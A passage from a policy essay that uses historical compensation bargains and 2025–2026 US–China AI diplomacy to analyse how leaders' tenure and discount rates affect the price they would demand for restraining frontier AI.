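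Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum during a dispute with Russia over an island in 2003, or when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. Russia, by then under Vladimir Putin, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Clinton said he felt a personal stake because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its weapons, and that no Ukrainian believed Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept them. Horbulin still says there was no alternative, since Ukraine could not have kept the warheads in working order.

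If Clinton is right, Ukraine gave up a benefit that would have mattered most 28 years later. A country that discounted at 3 per cent would value 100 in year 28 at 43 today. The secure leader from the earlier examples would value it at 10.7 and the insecure leader at 0.2. Clinton's remark suggests that leaders can care about a bargain's results long after they leave office, but his regret in 2023 is poor evidence of the weight he put on his legacy in 1994, when few people expected a major war.

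### North Korea: oil first, reactors later

In October 1994, between the Moscow and Budapest signings, the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for bombs, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it was to get heavy fuel oil, starting within three months and later reaching 500,000 tons a year. An American-led consortium was also to build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.

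Kim Jong Il had taken over when his father died in July 1994, and outsiders were unsure how long he would last. He ruled until he died in 2011. The early oil would have suited a leader who feared for his position, but it would also have suited a secure one, because the country was desperately short of energy and the oil replaced electricity that the frozen reactors would have produced. The promised reactors were scheduled for later because the United States wanted inspectors to account for North Korea's past nuclear work before it delivered the key components, so the schedule reflected American distrust of North Korea.

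Clinton wrote to Kim promising to use the full powers of his office to see the reactors built, subject to the approval of Congress. The Constitution required him to leave office in January 2001, two years before the target date. His party also lost control of Congress within weeks of the signing, and the new majority disliked paying for the oil. The project fell far behind schedule, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

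By then George W. Bush was president and openly sceptical of the agreement. In October 2002 his officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. The change of president probably hastened the collapse, but the suspected cheating and the delays had begun under Clinton. North Korea had received years of oil but no reactors, and it still had the frozen plant, which it quickly restarted.

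Iran's nuclear agreement is a clearer example of the risk that the payer will back out. Iran removed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before the main sanctions ended in January 2016. President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran had already regained access to money frozen abroad, and Trump could not take that back. But the trade and investment that were to come over many years largely vanished. From 2019 Iran exceeded the agreed limits in stages. Even a leader in no danger of losing office could learn from this to demand money before agreeing to AI restraint.

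### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In the North Korean and Iranian cases the payers pressed for restraint, whereas Ecuador proposed the bargain itself. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave a group of oil fields under the Yasuní national park untouched if the rest of the world paid about half of what the country would forgo, or roughly $3.6 billion over 13 years.

Donors worried that a later government could still drill for the oil. Ecuador tried to reassure them with certificates that promised refunds if drilling went ahead, and with a trust fund under the United Nations Development Programme. When Correa cancelled the offer in August 2013, the fund had received only about $13 million, well under 1 per cent of the amount requested. He blamed the international community and said that Ecuador needed the oil revenue to fight poverty.

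Short tenure does not explain this decision well. Correa had won re-election by a wide margin six months earlier and could expect to govern until 2017. Production began in 2016, soon enough for him to benefit. A secure leader with a payoff a few years away should ask for close to its full value, and the donors had offered almost nothing. His need for money would also explain the decision, so the case can't show whether that or his expected time in office mattered more.

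In August 2023, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorians who voted in a referendum chose to stop drilling in those fields, although no foreign payment was on offer. The comparison with the leader's price is imperfect, because opinion had ten years to change and voters could already see the oil project. Even so, a leader's price and the electorate's price for the same restraint may differ greatly. In an AI bargain, a payer who found the leader's price too high might do better to wait for a vote, if voters feared the technology enough.

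### Norway's payments for Brazilian forest

In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 through a new Amazon Fund. Instead of paying early, it tied its contributions to how far deforestation had already fallen. Satellites made the decline fairly easy to check, so Norway took almost no risk of paying for a promise that Brazil then broke. A Brazilian state bank spent the money on conservation and development projects.

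President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accepted these terms although he had to leave office at the start of 2011, before most of the instalments were due. He expected his party to stay in power, and it did, so he may have valued the later payments. But Brazil had started to reduce deforestation before the offer and was partly collecting money for a policy he already wanted, so his low price may reflect that preference more than his view of the future.

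A change of government disrupted Brazil's deal, as payer risk had disrupted Iran's. Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, and his government dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund. Norway suspended its contributions that August as deforestation rose. Hundreds of millions of dollars sat unused in the fund, and the prospect of more did not persuade Bolsonaro to change course. He had little to lose by refusing, and Harstad designed his repayable loans to fix this weakness. Lula revived the fund when he returned to office in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support.

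Payment after the event can also fail without a hostile successor, as it did in Indonesia. Norway offered Indonesia a similar sum in 2010. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid for an emissions reduction that the two sides had already discussed and verified. Easy verification helps the recipient only if the payer then acts on the result. The two countries signed a new agreement a year later.

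In November 2025 Norway also pledged about $3 billion in loans over ten years to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, provided that others contributed enough. The fund is to pay many forest countries out of its investment returns, so an election in one of them should matter less to its survival. Turnover of leaders would still weaken the incentive to conserve, as Harstad warned.

### What would separate the explanations

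Negotiators' own words are the most direct evidence of their motives, but they vary with the audience, and few leaders would admit that they wanted the money before they lost an election. Kravchuk stressed Russia and hardship to Clinton, who could provide protection and aid. To parliament he stressed the conditions he had met. In retirement he spoke of American pressure, dangerous warheads and $700 million from Washington. Pifer says the $700 million included support for economic and political reform, so it was not simply payment for disarming.

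Official minutes have gaps too. Pifer writes that Kravchuk had second thoughts on the evening of Clinton's visit, and that Clinton warned him in private that backing out would seriously damage relations. The White House's record of their formal meeting contains neither the doubts nor the warning. Ukraine may therefore have signed under more pressure, and with less interest in the compensation, than the published terms suggest.

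Changes in a leader's demands would be better evidence of her motives than the reasons she gives. If her expected time in office drives those demands, she should press for earlier payment when her position weakens and accept later payment when it recovers, even if the payer and her country's finances stay the same. Successive drafts of a treaty, compared with her private polling or reports of unrest, could show whether she did. A successor with a full term ahead should also be willing to accept later payment, unless the early demands came from a distrust of the payer that the successor shares.

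A government that urgently needs cash but trusts the payer can borrow against a guaranteed promise, as Russia's atomic energy ministry in effect did with the American advance. If it rejects such a loan and still wants the compensation itself sooner, urgent need is a weak explanation. If payments are timed to make verification easy, they should follow each completed step, regardless of when the election falls. Ukraine's fuel deliveries largely followed its warhead transfers in this way, so the schedule is better evidence of mutual distrust than of Kravchuk's discount rate.

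The most useful records for AI bargains would be those of offers that leaders turned down. Governments rarely publish rejected offers, but their archives usually keep them, and researchers might begin with the drafts from 1993 and 1994. A payer could also ask each leader to choose between two packages of equal cost, a smaller one paid immediately and a larger one paid later and held until then by a trusted third party.

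## What leaders have said and done about AI, 2025 to 2026

No government is publicly known to have offered another compensation for AI restraint, so no leader has had to say what they would accept. But three developments concern AI directly, unlike the evidence from forests and warheads. The presidents of the United States and China met three times between May and November 2026, Washington traded AI chips for restrictions in the Gulf, and American voters had a chance to react to the data centres that AI needs.

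### Forecasts and terms of office

President Donald Trump must leave office on 20 January 2029. President Xi Jinping has no such date because China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and his more powerful post, general secretary of the Communist Party, never had a formal term limit.

Targets and forecasts for advanced AI fall on both sides of 2029. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median of 2050 for AGI among its experts. These dates refer to different things, since OpenAI's target covers one kind of work, while the 2050 median requires AI to beat a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical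 occupation. The median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

The pricing formula gives the following values in December 2026 for an AGI payoff of 100 and no legacy weight. The president in the table is certain to govern until January 2029 and then leave.

| Payoff arrives | President leaving in January 2029 | Insecure leader | Secure leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 96.3 | 75.0 | 90.5 |
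| October 2032 | 0 | 26.1 | 62.7 |
| Mid-2050 | 0 | 0.4 | 15.3 |

If the payoff comes in March 2028, all three leaders want at least three-quarters of its full value, and the one with the least time left wants the most. Their prices differ far more if it comes in 2032. If it comes in 2050, even the secure leader's price is low, and her constant 5 per cent hazard understates the risk to any real ruler over so long a period. Xi would be 97 by then and Trump 104. The difference between their tenures therefore matters mainly if AGI arrives between 2029 and perhaps the late 2030s.

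If it took a year to turn an automated researcher's work into economic growth or military strength, the AGI payoff would come about two months after the president left office, and his price would fall from 96.3 to zero. Nobody can forecast AGI that precisely, so a real president would have to weigh the chances. If he saw a one-in-three chance that the payoff would come in March 2028, and otherwise expected it after his term, he would value it at about 32. He might also put some weight on a later payoff if he expected an ally to succeed him.

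### What AI already pays

A leader can gain from AI well before AGI. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in November 2026 that AI was having a "material impact" on global growth. World trade was growing by 4.6 per cent, largely because of the AI investment boom, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). China, as host, used the meeting in Shenzhen to show off its robots and progress in AI. Trump told the other leaders that he had helped bring trillions of dollars of investment to the United States. Afterwards he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

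Suppose the boom is worth 5 a year to a leader while she governs, and restraint would end it. A president who leaves in January 2029 would then ask for about 10 in exchange for restraint, even if he expected AGI in October 2032 and placed no value on it. The secure leader already wants 62.7 for AGI itself, and would add about 23 for the years before it. The boom accounts for everything the president asks for, but only about a quarter of what the secure leader does.

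An agreement that limited only frontier AI would leave some of the boom intact, since hospitals and offices could keep buying permitted systems. How much would survive depends on what investors are paying for. Restraint might do little harm to share prices if they reflect present uses of AI, but prices could fall on the day a leader signed if they reflect hopes of AGI in the 2030s. That fall would bring a distant loss into her term, much as signature bonuses let Congolese ministers collect the value of slow-yielding mines at once. A leader with no personal interest in the 2030s might therefore still demand a lot in return for giving up AGI.

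### From "no brakes" to "joint guardrails"

In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI. Xi first commented on the plan at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, and Trump had flown home before the summit began.

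By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At their Washington summit, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

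Neither measure requires a country to give up any AI development. As Xi went home, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, and said the leading country should not open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Two weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had asked for an extra year or two. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. How much a leader loses from a delay depends on how long he expects to stay in office. If the AGI payoff would otherwise come in March 2028, the secure leader loses 7.0 from a one-year delay and the insecure leader loses 15.4. The president who leaves in January 2029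 loses all 96.3, the same as if his country had given up AGI for ever.

Trump next signed an accord with the heads of six American companies on 29 September. It contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In early December, officials and companies set deadlines for each company to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord concerns how companies supervise their models and sets no limit on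 how capable those models may become, so it is not AI restraint in the sense used here.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

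Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account, reported in the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes this difference and recalls that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military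 AI*.

The incident channel had made little visible progress. In September the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish it. In November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear.

### Why these statements don't reveal a discount rate

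Trump's refusal to slow down would fit a leader with two years left who hopes for AGI in 2028, but it would also fit one with thirty years left who believes his country is ahead and will stay ahead. Trump himself gives rivalry as the reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leading firm may prefer to keep racing when safety is too far behind.

Trump may also doubt that AI is dangerous. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. A leader who expects little harm from AI will want a high price for restraint, however long they expect to stay in office. Nobody offered Trump anything in exchange for slowing down, so his refusal shows at most that his price was above zero.

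Xi's support for international rules is just as hard to interpret. It could reflect a long horizon, but a country that is behind also benefits from rules that slow the country ahead of it. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Xi has also promoted open-source AI to developing countries, so an international organisation based in China could bring him influence and markets well before AGI.

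The change in Trump's language between September and November can't have much to do with tenure, because his remaining time in office shrank by only eight weeks. In that time, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) carried a projection that Democrats would take control of the Senate, and a series of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Either might have made guardrails more attractive to him, or he may have wanted something to announce after a trip with few concrete results.

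The trade results of the summits look more like what a leader with little time left in office would seek. China plans to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, the last two full years of Trump's term. George Chen, a consultant, told The Straits Times that a deal on farm goods could help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections. But many trade deals cover only a few years, and neither government said these purchases were in exchange for concessions on AI. If the two governments do bargain over AI restraint, they could use their existing Board of Trade to deliver benefits to each other's farmers or miners within months.

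### What voters asked for

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. Another survey that autumn, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. Neither question included how much growth or income people might lose from a slower pace, so the answers don't show how much they would give up for it.

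In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most voters thought that AI does more harm than good. But when CBS News (2026) asked voters for their most important issue in its general exit poll, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll behind *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 42 per cent of registered voters called limits on data centres very important or the most important issue. Asked separately what would decide their vote, 48 per cent named the cost of living.

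Voters also approved the vast majority of ballot measures to restrict local data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval for new centres.

A voter who objects to a data centre next door may be worried about water or the environment and not mind one in another state. These results are weak evidence that voters want to slow frontier AI, and still weaker evidence that they would support an agreement with China. But they suggest that a leader could win votes by announcing limits on construction. In the earlier example of a president's reservation price, signing an AI agreement lowered his chance of re-election. If voters rewarded him for signing, the electoral part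 of his price would become negative, and he might accept restraint for less than the AGI payoff was worth to him.

Two Democrats who focused their campaigns on data centres, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, won their races. Their wins don't show how many votes the issue gained them, because only 38 per cent of voters approved of Trump and many were unhappy about prices.

Trump continued to support data centres after the midterms, urging communities to demand payment from them rather than shut them out. His position fits List and Sturm's finding that American governors followed their own preferences more closely once they could not run again. However, he had held the same position before the midterms, so there was no change that a term limit could explain. Republicans who hope to succeed him in 2028 have more reason to listen to these voters. A payer who wants American restraint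 might get it for less from the next candidate than from the president.

### Chips in return for restrictions

The United Arab Emirates has accepted restrictions in return for AI technology. In 2024 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, to stop chips from reaching unauthorised users, and to build or finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

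The deal brought prestige immediately, but the chips took longer. American officials argued for months over security and Emirati investment, and issued the first licences only in October 2025. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Mohamed bin Zayed belongs to a ruling dynasty, so under the theories of autocracy he would probably be fairly content to receive the chips in instalments. But American distrust explains the schedule at least as well. Washington feared that the chips would end up in China, and releasing them in batches let it check where the first ones went before sending more. Ukraine's fuel deliveries followed its warhead transfers for a similar reason.

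The Emirates accepted limits on their suppliers and on who could use their chips, and in return they got more computing power to develop AI. They did not promise to forgo frontier AI, which a restraint agreement would ask a state to do. Chips would be risky compensation for that promise, because the same chips can run a hospital's systems or help train a frontier model. The reactor fuel Ukraine received was too weakly enriched for bombs, but whoever sent advanced chips would need inspectors to check how the recipient used them.

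China's case shows that a state may also place little value on chips offered in return for restraint, however soon they arrive, if it distrusts its supplier or wants to become independent of it. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, and that China was ordering few of them because it wanted to build up its own industry.

The supplier can also change its terms under the same leader. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened rules on the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Later that week Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none. A Chinese leader who had accepted chips or computing power in yearly instalments would have had reason to worry about payer risk.

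### AI as protection for rulers

For some rulers, the most valuable thing about AI may be that it helps them stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared outbreaks of unrest in Chinese localities with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and places that had bought more then saw less unrest in conditions that usually bring protesters out, such as good weather. The companies that won these contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers. The purchases therefore seem to have helped both the government keep control and the AI industry grow.

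The researchers could not assign the purchases at random, and a local government that buys cameras may also tighten security in other ways. But a later trade study by the same team found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This is consistent with rulers wanting the technology for protection.

Most dictators face more danger from coups than from protesters. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) found that, among autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings about a tenth. If the secure leader's 5 per cent hazard has the same make-up, AI that eliminated the risk of an uprising would lower her hazard to 4.5 per cent and raise the value of her remaining time in office only from 12.5 to 13.3 years. A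 system that monitored her generals could add more.

More capable AI might have much larger effects, though they wouldn't necessarily help the present ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI able to replace soldiers and officials could let a small group seize power without the cooperation that coups have always needed. A ruler who controlled such systems could rely less on his winning coalition. If the head of his security service or an AI company controlled them, he might be in more danger than before. As calculated earlier, a secure leader asks far more for giving up AGI if it would protect him than if it would endanger him, and the research on facial recognition can't show which is more likely.

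That research also concerns technology rulers already have. An agreement on frontier AI could leave existing surveillance systems in place, so a ruler who wanted them mainly to control crowds might lose little by signing.

### Ageing leaders and the cost of delay

Leaders might also want AGI for themselves. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He leaves out future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing will kill everyone alive today unless someone finds a way to stop it.

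Bostrom's simplest example is a person with 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept her risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, she could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Developing it would then raise her life expectancy as long as the chance of a fatal catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. His fuller models allow for progress in safety, discounting and the possibility that people value each additional year less. For many of the values he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

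Older people need a much larger cut in risk to justify waiting. Suppose AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a year's delay would lower it. An 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying during that year should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 5.1 percentage points. For a younger person with a 0.5 per cent chance of dying, a cut of 0.4 points is enough. Both figures assume that life after AGI would be so long that a year more or less before it hardly matters.

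Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. If either thought this way, money would do little to make up for what he would lose. An old leader might give up the benefits of AGI in 2050 in exchange for almost nothing, since he does not expect to live to see them, but strongly resist a delay from 2028 to 2030. A leader who cared mainly about his grandchildren might favour that delay, because they would lose more years of life in a catastrophe than he would.

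There is little evidence that leaders reason like this. In September 2025, microphones in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility that people might live to 150 this century. This was small talk on the way to a parade, and it does not show what either man would give up to get AGI. Bostrom's argument also depends on superintelligence producing new medicine quickly. If treatments took fifteen years to develop, an 80-year-old would be unlikely to benefit.

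### Agreements between leaders who will leave

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Under the US Constitution, Trump has 26 months left in office. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI dialogue could become such an institution if officials keep meeting after the presidents lose interest or leave office.

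Published proposals for AI agreements contain little about leader turnover. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence has no end date and would probably have to outlast everyone who signed it. The plan discussed in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which runs from 2029 to 2040, would need the support of whoever wins the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. Neither text schedules payments around the recipients' terms in office. A proposal could do so without naming anyone, for instance by paying part of the compensation soon after each change of government, once the new leader has confirmed the commitment.

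Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree an AI pact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico. After about four months in office, he said that the importance of AI had changed enormously since he took over. His model is Gordon Brown, who built his political legacy by bringing rich countries together after the 2008 financial crisis.

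Burnham needs American and Chinese approval for his pact, and few people know what it would contain. He could claim credit for it on the day of the summit, even if its benefits came decades later. If the pact restricted frontier AI, Trump would have about 14 months left to carry it out, and the next American president would then decide whether to continue.
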